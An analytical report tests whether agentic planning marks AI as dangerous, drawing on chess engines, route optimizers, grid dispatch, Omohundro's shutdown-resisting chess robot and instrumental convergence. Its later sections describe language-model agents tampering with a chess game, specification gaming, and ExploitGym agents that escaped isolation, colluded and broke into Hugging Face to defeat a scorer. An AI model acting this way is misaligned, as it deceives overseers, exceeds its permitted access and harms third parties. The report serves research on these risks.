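# Counterexamples to agentic planning as the criterion for dangerous AI

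## The criterion and what would count against it

Arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe often depend on the system making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls this agentic planning. A reader of that literature can easily conclude that agentic planning is what marks an AI system as dangerous. This report calls that simple rule the criterion.

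Two familiar kinds of program are possible counterexamples to the criterion. A chess engine plans each move by looking ahead through possible moves and replies, scoring the positions they lead to, and picking the move with the best prospects. It does this better than any human, yet it isn't dangerous. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, need not plan. It can do a great deal of damage by repeating a fixed routine of finding a vulnerable machine and copying itself there. The criterion is too broad if the engine is a fair example, and too narrow if the worm is. Whether they are fair examples depends on what "planning" and "dangerous" mean.

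### What counts as agentic planning

Carlsmith bases his idea of agentic planning on the kind of thinking people do when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it, or work out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cut it down. As he describes it, the system has a model of how its possible actions cause outcomes, and it selects actions by how well those outcomes score on some set of criteria. These criteria are its objectives, and they can be quite complicated. Some algorithms do both parts explicitly, for instance by searching over sequences of actions and evaluating each one, or by working backwards from a desired end state.

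A system meets Carlsmith's criterion if it does something close enough to these parts, at some level of abstraction, that an observer can predict its behavior by supposing that it plans. The parts don't have to be found inside the machine. People already apply this standard to each other, however brains actually work. Defenders of the criterion therefore can't dismiss the chess engine as a counterexample because it only shuffles numbers, since treating it as a planner predicts its moves very well. Nor can critics count a worm as a planner just because people loosely say it is "trying" to spread. Carlsmith says he stresses planning partly because people will happily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but are less tempted to say that it is planning to.

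The definition is a broad one, and he lists what he leaves out of it:

- The system needs no explicit objective function (the formula that an optimization procedure maximizes), and it need not be helpful to think of it as maximizing expected utility.
- Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. It may plan toward a single action, and only once someone has given it a task.
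- It need not plan all the time. People don't either: pulling a hand off a hot stove is closer to a reflex.
- It needs no particular set of actions. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, and its plans may concern nothing more than how to spend its own computation.
- It need not learn after deployment or modify itself.
- It need not be a single module.
- Observers need not be able to tell easily whether it is planning.

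His example for the point about modules is an automated chief executive. One component predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks. Together they pursue the company's earnings within the law, though no single component does. Showing that each part of a system is a non-planner therefore does not show that the whole system is a non-planner, and anyone who offers a dangerous non-planner as a counterexample has to specify the system's boundaries.

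The last item on the list raises a different problem. If planning can be hard to detect, some disputed cases will stay disputed no matter how long people watch the system run.

Carlsmith says the criterion is met by MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game such as chess, Go or an Atari game to plan its moves. He also includes its relatives AlphaZero and AlphaGo and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills and randomly twitching robots. The most useful of these examples is the forest fire, which he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace. A fire tends to bring about a certain kind of outcome fairly robustly, which is enough to satisfy many proposed definitions of agency. It doesn't satisfy his because nothing in a fire models the outcome and acts on the model.

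He leaves open whether two systems meet the criterion. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, executes flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he could not say whether it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions. GPT-3, a language model trained to predict human text, might be doing something like planning as it writes, but its output would not show whether it is. He rules out a system that merely produces a plan. For example, a language model that completes the prompt "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:" generates a plan without choosing its words to promote any objective of its own.

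These examples were for 2021, when most of the systems that clearly met the criterion played games. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith judges that existing AI agents already plan and act on their plans, "at least in weak forms". He repeats that a language model asked for a business plan does not choose its text by predicting the text's consequences. If he is right about the agents, the criterion now has to be used to distinguish among systems that people already use for ordinary work.

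### Capability and strategic awareness

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that have two properties besides planning, and he never says that planning alone makes a system dangerous. The first property is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. Playing Go at a superhuman level presumably does not count. He admits that the standard is imprecise and that he set it low on purpose, because he wanted a condition that is necessary for risk, not sufficient. He has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both, and doubts that one exists.

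The second property is strategic awareness. A planner has it if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, the system should be able to use these models to predict, roughly as accurately as a person would, what would follow if it gained extra computing power or resisted being switched off. AlphaGo fails because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too, since they seem to combine map-style route planning with short-range predictions about traffic. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and the system has to use this knowledge in making plans. Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

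So the bare criterion is stronger than anything he asserts. It is still worth testing. If a chess engine is harmless, we want to know whether that is because its planning is confined to a board, because skill at chess confers no power, or for some reason that neither added property captures.

### From planning to power

The link between planning and danger is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. In outline, a planner compares actions by their predicted outcomes. If its model is broad enough to include its own hardware, its resources and the people who might switch it off, some of the plans available to it will begin by getting money or computing power, or by preventing a shutdown. Such plans will often score well because they leave more options open for reaching the objective, whatever it is. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini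 (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Although that goal doesn't mention money, the system could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers to search the space of possible proofs.

Some goals make power more useful than others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", then points out that survival helps the coffee-fetcher only until the errand is done. Only goals of broad scope favor survival and resources on a large scale. This is in some tension with the list above, because a system can be an agentic planner and have only short errands to run, and the argument from planning to power-seeking is much weaker for such a system. Carlsmith's 2025 essay therefore adds conditions on agency and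 motivation, including a long enough time horizon.

As an early illustration, Carlsmith reports an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world containing movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders even locked a ramp in their room before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith grants that the environment was very simple, that the designers were not trying to discourage this behavior, and that it isn't clear how much planning to attribute to the agents. The last doubt matters for the criterion because, if the agents were not planning, the experiment shows that training can produce a tendency to acquire resources without planning.

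Others have tried to make the claim precise. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose result the 2022 paper summarizes, define the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. They prove that in many environments the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move toward high-power states. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a "random agent", an expected-utility maximizer with a randomly generated utility function, which chooses between branches of a decision tree. A ranking of the branches represents a convergent instrumental goal if the random agent is likely to choose the higher-ranked branch. Both approaches achieve precision by assuming that goals are randomly generated. Bales and colleagues object that designers, training methods and data will constrain the goals of real systems, so a result about most possible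 goals might be true but irrelevant.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap earlier in the reasoning. He separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to conflate: that power would help a wide range of agents reach their goals, that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, but most defenses establish something closer to the first. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith has since conceded part of this. He now thinks that his 2021 account left instrumental convergence too amorphous, and that predicting power-seeking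 requires weighing all of an agent's options and motives together.

If the link holds in at least some cases, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether harm comes from a planner, because a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to correct it, perhaps by misleading them, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. Most technological damage is passive. A plane crash or a reactor meltdown may be terrible, but nuclear contamination isn't trying to avoid getting cleaned up. He accepts that systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but he expects the power they already have to limit that harm. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it reached an existential scale.

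The worm doesn't fit this contrast neatly, because it keeps spreading while people clean up after it. Carlsmith addresses such cases in one sentence of a footnote, where he says that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical self-replicating nanomachines) are more like an adversary than contamination is, but still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

### Necessary, sufficient, and at what size

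The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life, but they are not sufficient, since a place can have both and no people. Planning is sufficient for danger if every planner is dangerous, and necessary if everything dangerous is a planner. A harmless chess engine that plans can count only against the first claim, and a dangerous worm that doesn't plan only against the second. Someone who claims only that planning is necessary can therefore accept any number of harmless chess engines. A defender might also mean only that most of the danger comes from planners. Refuting that would take many exceptions, or a few very large ones.

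The criterion also needs to specify how much harm counts as "dangerous". Carlsmith imagines an AI system running an electrical grid that, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People could be badly hurt even though the system doesn't try to gain or keep power. Bales and colleagues note that self-driving cars have killed pedestrians. These harms are local, meaning that they affect particular people or places while the society around them carries on. Catastrophic harm devastates the world at large, and starts roughly at Carlsmith's threshold for high-impact power-seeking, which is more than $1 trillion of total damage. Existential harm destroys humanity's long-term potential, in Carlsmith's argument by permanently disempowering nearly everyone. Bales and colleagues use "catastrophic" for both catastrophic and existential harm.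 The two are worth distinguishing because a civilization can recover from a trillion-dollar loss, and Carlsmith accordingly uses a separate premise to get from one to the other.

The same system can count for the criterion at one scale of harm and against it at another. Carlsmith counts self-driving cars as planners, and they have done local harm, but nobody thinks one could end human control of the future. They are therefore a counterexample to the claim that planning is sufficient for existential danger, but not to the claim that it is sufficient for local danger. Similarly, a non-planning worm that destroyed a trillion dollars' worth of equipment would refute the claim that only planners cause catastrophes, but not the claim that only planners threaten extinction. There are no past cases of harm on that scale, so any argument about whether a non-planner could cause it has to extrapolate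 from smaller cases.

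## Chess engines and other game players

A chess engine is the clearest candidate for a harmless planner, because programmers wrote its planning procedure, game-tree search, by hand and anyone can follow it. The engine lists the legal moves in the current position, the opponent's legal replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, building a branching tree of possible continuations. Most branches are far too long to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth, scores the positions it has reached, and works backwards from the scores to choose its move.

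A simple evaluation function scores a chess position by comparing the two sides on material, mobility and king safety. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, by convention 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Mobility is the number of moves a side can make, and king safety is how well its king is sheltered from attack. The score is measured in pawns.

Suppose the engine is playing White in a level position and looks two moves ahead, one for each side. In this small example, it considers three moves for White and two replies to each. It adds a tenth of a pawn to White's score for each legal move White has beyond Black's total. The six resulting positions might have the following invented scores.

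| White's move | Black's reply | Material | Mobility | King safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Rook takes queen | −8.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −8.5 |
| Queen takes pawn | King steps aside | +1.0 | +0.4 | 0 | +1.4 |
| Knight to the center | Bishop comes out | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Knight to the center | Pawn advances | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| White castles | Bishop comes out | 0 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
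| White castles | Pawn advances | 0 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The engine gives each White move the lower of its two scores, which is the result if Black chooses the reply that is worst for White. That gives −8.5 for the queen capture, +0.3 for the knight move and +0.1 for castling, so the engine moves the knight. In symbols, if s(m, r) is the score after move m and reply r, the engine picks the m that maximizes the minimum of s(m, r) over all replies r. If it had looked only one move ahead, it would have taken the pawn and lost its queen.

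The engine can also skip some replies. Once it knows that the knight move is worth +0.3 and finds a reply to castling that scores +0.1, it doesn't need to check any other replies to castling, because castling can't be better than the knight move. Stockfish 17 still uses this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, although a small neural network now helps with the scoring. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17 the strongest engine of its time.

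DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source follower, Leela Chess Zero, search differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela uses a neural network to guide its search. One output of the network suggests which moves to explore, and another predicts who will win from a given position. The search mostly visits moves that do well on either measure, and Leela then plays the most-visited move. Both designs are agentic planners in Carlsmith's sense.

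### Power that stops at the edge of the board

Chess engines show a version of instrumental convergence, because they favor advantages that help with almost any plan. An extra rook helps with both attacking the king and promoting a pawn, mobility keeps options open, and a side needs to keep its king safe to carry out any plan at all. In a handwritten evaluation function, programmers put these preferences in. Leela, however, learned from games against itself, using only the result of each game and the findings of its own search. When Sandmann and colleagues measured which chess concepts each layer of its network favors, they found that the later layers increasingly favor safe play, so a system trained to win had learned to protect its own side in the game.

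More computing power, a resource off the board, would also help a chess engine win. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament in which Leela's move-suggesting network scored 2292 Elo without search, and a version of Leela with 400 steps of search per move scored 2858. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of that size means the stronger player takes roughly 96% of the points. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a chess player therefore has reason to seek computing power, but no engine does.

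A chess engine is harmless because it represents only the game. The standard text notation for a position records the pieces, whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. Ruoss and colleagues count 1,968 possible moves in the notation that engines use for their output. Nothing in either list refers to a processor, a power cable or a person, so the engine never considers a plan that begins with getting a faster computer. On this closed-world explanation of harmlessness, the engine does seek power, but only the kind that exists in its model and that its moves can obtain. For much the same reason, Carlsmith argues that AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness. Ruoss and colleagues likewise describe chess as a closed domain with limited impact on the real world.

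A closed world also prevents an engine from tampering with how it is scored. The engine can win only by reaching a position that the rules count as a win, and no legal move changes the rules or the recorded result. Its objective therefore still matches what its designers wanted, however hard it searches.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known argument that a chess player could be dangerous comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He opened "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) by asking whether any harm could come from building a chess-playing robot. He answered that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

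Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible future. The function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. A future in which the roboticist unplugs the robot contains no more wins, so it has very low utility, and preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, killing the roboticist becomes a subgoal too, because a utility function about chess includes no penalty for murder. The robot also has a reason to rob banks, because money would pay for chess books and tutors.

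How much effort a chess robot should put into avoiding being unplugged depends on its goal. Suppose someone is sure to unplug the robot unless it acts, and that it would win n more games if it stayed on. Suppose also that an attempt to protect itself succeeds with probability q and takes time in which it could have won c games. The attempt is worthwhile whenever qn is greater than c. In Omohundro's story, n grows with the length of the robot's future, so even a slim chance of success justifies a lot of effort. For a system that cares only about winning the current game, n is at most 1.

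A real chess engine differs from Omohundro's robot in several ways. Its search ranks positions within one game, and it has no preference between playing ten more games and playing none. It doesn't represent its own plug or a person reaching for it, and it can only move pieces. Omohundro's argument assumes more capable systems. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture (Omohundro, 2009), he describes them as sufficiently powerful systems that act in the world, can model the future effects of their actions, and can change their own software and hardware. They don't need a mechanical body. *The shutdown problem* points out that purely digital agents could also resist shutdown, for example by copying themselves to new servers.

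Omohundro uses the robot to argue about what would happen if someone put a chess player's objective into a system with a much wider model and many more actions. The robot is not evidence that chess engines are dangerous, and he doesn't offer it as such. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, find such arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Thorstad's bank-robbery objection also applies, since the robot robs banks only because Omohundro gave it a utility function based solely on chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, replies in effect that he chose chess because it seems harmless, and that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal. That reply leaves open whether the systems people train will have simple goals.

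### Chess without the search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess engine without search, which may be what makes an engine a planner. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict those estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move once, without going through the opponent's replies, and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

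The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain these results, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

Against other programs, the same network rated only 2299, while Stockfish reached as high as 2940. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network rated lower against programs than against humans: humans resign lost games that a program would play on, ratings from the two groups are hard to compare, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games it had already won. When several moves all looked close to certain wins, it might follow one winning plan on this move and another on the next, and never deliver mate.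 The researchers used Stockfish in such positions, so the grandmaster-level player still relied on some search to play consistently from one move to the next.

Later searchless networks play even better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one designed to play well rather than to imitate a search algorithm. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of similar size from that project beat theirs.

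Chess networks that run without a search program may still plan internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's move-suggesting network with its external search switched off. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. For each puzzle, they ran the network on a slightly changed position and copied its internal values for one square into a run on the original position. If the network then gives the right move a lower probability, the original values for that square held information needed to find the move.

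Leela's choice of move depended heavily on the square where its piece would land on its next turn, after the opponent's reply. Interfering with that square at one layer cut the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Interfering with the most sensitive unrelated square cut them by an average of 0.55. A simple model trained on the network's internal values could also identify the future move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues call this an existence proof and don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position.

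Sandmann and colleagues then found that the look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They checked which move the network would play at each layer, and in 8,648 puzzles of the kind Jenner's team used, the right answer appeared at an intermediate layer but was gone by the end. The look-ahead was working normally in these cases, but a preference for safe moves in the last layers overrode it, usually when the winning move was a sacrifice. Steering the network away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which another Leela network could checkmate in one move but gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute this to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration.

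These findings make the criterion difficult to apply. The definition requires a system to make plans *and* act on them, but Leela's network can work out a winning line and then play something else. We also don't know how far the evidence applies to DeepMind's network, since the look-ahead studies examined Leela's. Both networks learned from the output of a search program, so search shaped their training even though they don't run it during play.

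These differences don't seem to affect how dangerous the engines are. Stockfish searches millions of positions by an explicit procedure, Leela's network has learned some look-ahead, and DeepMind's may or may not have, but all are about equally harmless because they operate in a closed world. Their strength at chess doesn't depend on explicit search in any simple way either. If a network can acquire much of a search program's skill without its search routine, then finding no such routine in the code of a system that acts in the wider world would be little reassurance.

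GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, was the weakest player that Ruoss and colleagues tested, with a rating of 1755 against other programs. It was also the only one whose training covered much besides chess.

### The same goal in a wider world

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tried something close to Omohundro's thought experiment. It told language-model agents, which can operate a computer as well as write text, to beat a strong chess engine. Some tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often did this unprompted. Older language models did it only after Palisade told them normal play would not work.

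The agents' objective, much like an engine's, is to win the current game, whereas the robot's extended over a lifetime of future games. Some agents still found a way to win that no engine could represent. So a short task can be enough to lead a system to use means its users never intended, although only one game of chess was at stake here.

Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that a system satisfies the letter of its task in a way its designers didn't want. It is not limited to chess or to 2025. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight, and Grok 4 had the highest rate and Claude models the lowest. Training models to reason by reinforcement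 learning, which rewards success, substantially raised the rate. A larger reasoning budget had only a weak effect. If planning by itself caused specification gaming, we might expect a larger budget to have a stronger effect, though reasoning and planning are not the same thing.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's early account, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

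METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came to a different conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research, and found that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer anyway, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI was running no such check. They hoped that Hugging Face's servers held records that would show them how to get past the check.

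Omohundro anticipated something like this in the 2008 lecture, where he imagines a chess robot with an internal counter of the games it has won. If its objective is to make the counter as large as possible, it does better by raising the counter directly than by playing chess. The ExploitGym agents similarly sought a passing score, and they broke into another company's servers to get one.

Other parts of METR's account fit the robot less well. Instrumental reasoning explains much of what happened, but probably not all of it. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group, which a system focused on protecting itself would be unlikely to do. One agent urged another to take such a risk because it had no score left to lose, so part of this may be ordinary calculation, since self-protection isn't worth much when n in the arithmetic above is close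 to zero. METR also found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents.

One agent clearly did plan, though. It had prepared a mechanism that would interfere with the scorer after the agent submitted its answer. In its written reasoning, the agent gave the mechanism under a 5% chance of helping and perhaps over a 20% chance of ruining the task, then removed it. The agent was comparing actions by their predicted outcomes, as in the chess example.

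### Model, actions or capability

The scope of a system's model may make the difference. If Stockfish were connected to the internet, it would still produce only chess moves, because its search doesn't predict what else it could do with the connection. A wide range of available actions therefore adds little danger while the system's model is narrow.

The opposite case is a system that models much of the world but can take few kinds of action. GPT-3.5 comes close to this in DeepMind's tests. Its training text was full of computers, money and people, but it could only continue the written record of a game, and it played chess. This is weak evidence, since nobody has suggested that this particular model would have done anything worse with more freedom to act. Still, it fits the closed-world explanation. A planner must be able both to represent a harmful route and to take it, so removing either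 ability should keep it harmless. Restricting a system's actions is harder than it sounds, though. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but they communicated through a service meant for installing software.

Danger also depends on what an agent can do. An agent that understood everything about Hugging Face but couldn't break in would have been a nuisance at most. Stockfish is far better at chess than any language model in DeepMind's comparison, but chess skill isn't the kind of capability that matters here. A group of agents can also have capabilities that its members lack individually. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

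These comparisons all change several things at once. An ExploitGym agent has a broader model of the world than Stockfish, more available actions and skill at hacking. Training produced its procedure, whereas Stockfish's was written by hand, and agents might be able to fool its scorer, whereas the rules of chess are fixed. Any of these changes, or a combination, could explain the difference in harm. A cleaner experiment would give one capable language model the same game to win each time and vary only what it can do, or only what it knows about its surroundings.

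The July incident itself offers the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments, and only about 1,200 took part in the message board. METR says the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. If that is right, agents with much the same ability to plan behaved very differently depending on whether they could reach the goal honestly. However, METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that those agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever they were reading. The investigation also did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

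The criterion also can't explain the difference in harm between the two kinds of system. The attack caused serious local harm, though nowhere near a catastrophe. No chess engine has done anything comparable, although engines plan more deeply within their domain than any of these agents did. This shows that planning alone isn't enough to make a system dangerous. It doesn't show that only a closed world can keep a planner safe, since industrial solvers plan with models of real roads and factories, and people act on the results.

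## Route planners, schedulers and other deployed optimizers

Companies and public agencies use planning programs to choose the order in which a driver delivers parcels, which power stations run, and which crew flies which plane. Unlike a chess engine, which models only its game, these programs model real roads, generators and aircraft, and their plans change how these are used. If these programs are harmless too, the closed-world explanation needs some adjustment.

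Most of these programs work on problems with the same structure. The variables are the decisions open to the program, such as whether a van goes straight from one customer to another. The constraints rule out combinations that are impossible or forbidden. The objective is a formula that scores each possible plan, and the solver searches for the plan with the best score. This fits Carlsmith's description of planning closely. His definition also requires a system to carry out its plans. Some of these programs do this by sending commands straight to machines, but a route planner gives instructions to a driver, so it meets the definition only if we count the driver as part of the system.

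### The value of a fifth driver

Suppose a small delivery company runs x express rounds and y ordinary rounds each day. An express round earns $300 and an ordinary one earns $200. Each round takes one of the company's four drivers, and each express round also takes one of its three vans fit for express work. The company wants to maximize its earnings, which are 3x + 2y in hundreds of dollars, where x + y is at most 4, x is at most 3, and neither x nor y can be negative.

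This problem is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints contain no squares or products of variables. If a linear program like this one has a best score, at least one corner of the region that satisfies the constraints achieves it. At the corners here, running nothing earns 0, three express rounds earn 9, four ordinary rounds earn 8, and three express rounds plus one ordinary round earn 11, so the last plan is best.

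With a fifth driver, the company could add an ordinary round and raise its profit from 11 to 13. This increase of 2 is the shadow price of a driver, the amount by which the best score would rise if the company had one more. The shadow price of an express van is 1, because a fourth van would let one driver switch from an ordinary round to an express one. Solvers usually report these prices along with the plan. Four drivers at 2 and three vans at 1 add up to the whole profit of 11.

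Shadow prices give a small, exact picture of instrumental convergence. The table keeps the constraints the same and changes only what the company wants.

| Objective | Best score with four drivers | Best score with five | Value of the fifth driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| 5x + y | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| x + 4y | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| x | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Another driver would help a company pursue any of three quite different goals, but not if it cares only about express rounds, because then it runs out of vans before drivers.

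The solver computes what an extra driver is worth, but it can't add one to the plan because no variable represents hiring. Let h be the number of extra drivers the company hires, at a cost of 1 each. The objective becomes 3x + 2y − h, and x + y can be as large as 4 + h. Each new driver brings in 2 and costs 1, so the solver makes h as large as possible. If the company caps hiring at ten, the solver sets h to 10 and the score is 21. Without a cap, the score can grow forever, and the solver reports that the problem has no maximum.

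The solving method and the value of a driver are the same in both versions, but the solver acquires resources once the model contains an action for doing so. How much it acquires depends on the rest of the problem. The solver would hire nobody if hiring cost more than 2, and it would stop after five hires if customers wanted only six ordinary rounds a day, much as the coffee-fetcher has no use for survival once the errand is done.

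This hiring is not power-seeking in the sense that worries Carlsmith, because the company defined the variable and chose the cap. The worrying case is a system that finds such an action when nobody has listed it as an option, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned a service for installing software into a way to exchange messages.

### Parcels, electricity and flight crews

*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the delivery company UPS built its route planner, ORION, and gives the mathematics. For a single driver, the main variables record which customer comes directly after which, when each visit starts, and where each customer falls in the route. The objective adds up the costs of driving, serving customers and waiting, and penalties for arriving late or visiting a customer much earlier or later in the route than usual.

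A typical UPS driver makes 140 to 160 stops, and 140 stops have about 10^241 possible orders. UPS found that an exact method would take too long, so its route planner, ORION, repeatedly improves a route without guaranteeing the best one. While workers load the vans, ORION builds a new route for each van every minute.

ORION cost $295 million to develop and deploy and had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. UPS expected to have it guiding all 55,000 of its US drivers by the end of 2016, cutting 100 million miles of driving and saving $300 million to $400 million a year. These are the company's own figures, checked by a group in its finance department with no stake in the project. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can still beat ORION.

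In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Levis values saving one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, and saving one minute at $14.6 million. These figures aren't strictly shadow prices, but they similarly estimate what a small change in resources is worth to UPS. ORION's routing problem has no variable for hiring a driver or moving a parcel to another van, so people make those changes. Local planners used ORION's routes to assign work to vans more accurately and to redesign the standard routes that ORION partly follows, which produced further savings. A solver's output can therefore lead people to change its resources, if they find the changes worthwhile, even when the solver has no action for making them.

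Electricity dispatch involves people less directly. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, has a program that chooses which generators, batteries and large customers will balance supply and demand. On December 5, 2025, it began using the program to plan energy and reserves together (ERCOT, 2025). According to ENGIE Resources' *ERCOT Rolls Out RTC+B* (2025), a notice from an energy retailer, the program does this every five minutes. If it uses capacity held in reserve, it assigns other resources to replace it. The program therefore maintains a reserve that the grid may need later, but this does nothing to keep the program itself running.

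ERCOT (2026) expects the new design to save over $1 billion a year and to reduce manual interventions by operators. Drake (2026), in *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*, reports for ERCOT that the benefits so far match expectations. ERCOT is assessing its own system after less than four months, though RTO Insider's *ERCOT Successfully Deploys Real-time Co-optimization* (2025) notes that most other regional grid operators already use the mechanism. Here too, acquisition happens outside the program, which can't build a power station but produces prices that may persuade an investor to build one.

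Airline crew scheduling is another standard use of optimization. A typical program starts from a large set of possible trips, each a sequence of flights that begins and ends at a crew's home airport. It then picks the cheapest collection of trips that gives every flight a crew. Limits on working hours rule out some trips in advance, and the program cannot act to change those limits, even if longer hours would save a lot of money.

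### Planners on spacecraft

Spacecraft planners come closer to Omohundro's robot, because they run on the machine they control. In May 1999, NASA put a program called Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a probe on its way to an asteroid. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* (2000) that operators gave the program goals, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours, instead of a timed list of commands. A planner worked out the tasks, an executive program carried them out, and a third component diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

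The executive program could act to keep a goal satisfied. Bernard and colleagues give the example of keeping a device on for a certain period. If the program detected that the device was off, it would issue the commands needed to turn it back on. This is resistance to shutdown on a very small scale, though to the shutdown of the device rather than the agent.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that on the second day the agent failed to turn off the engine as planned, because two parts of its software were each waiting for the other. Engineers investigated and ended the run. They could disable the agent with a single command, and a separate program controlled all its communication with the rest of the spacecraft. The agent's models described the spacecraft, so it presumably couldn't predict that they would stop it, and it would have had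 little means of preventing that anyway. A shorter run later that week met the remaining test objectives.

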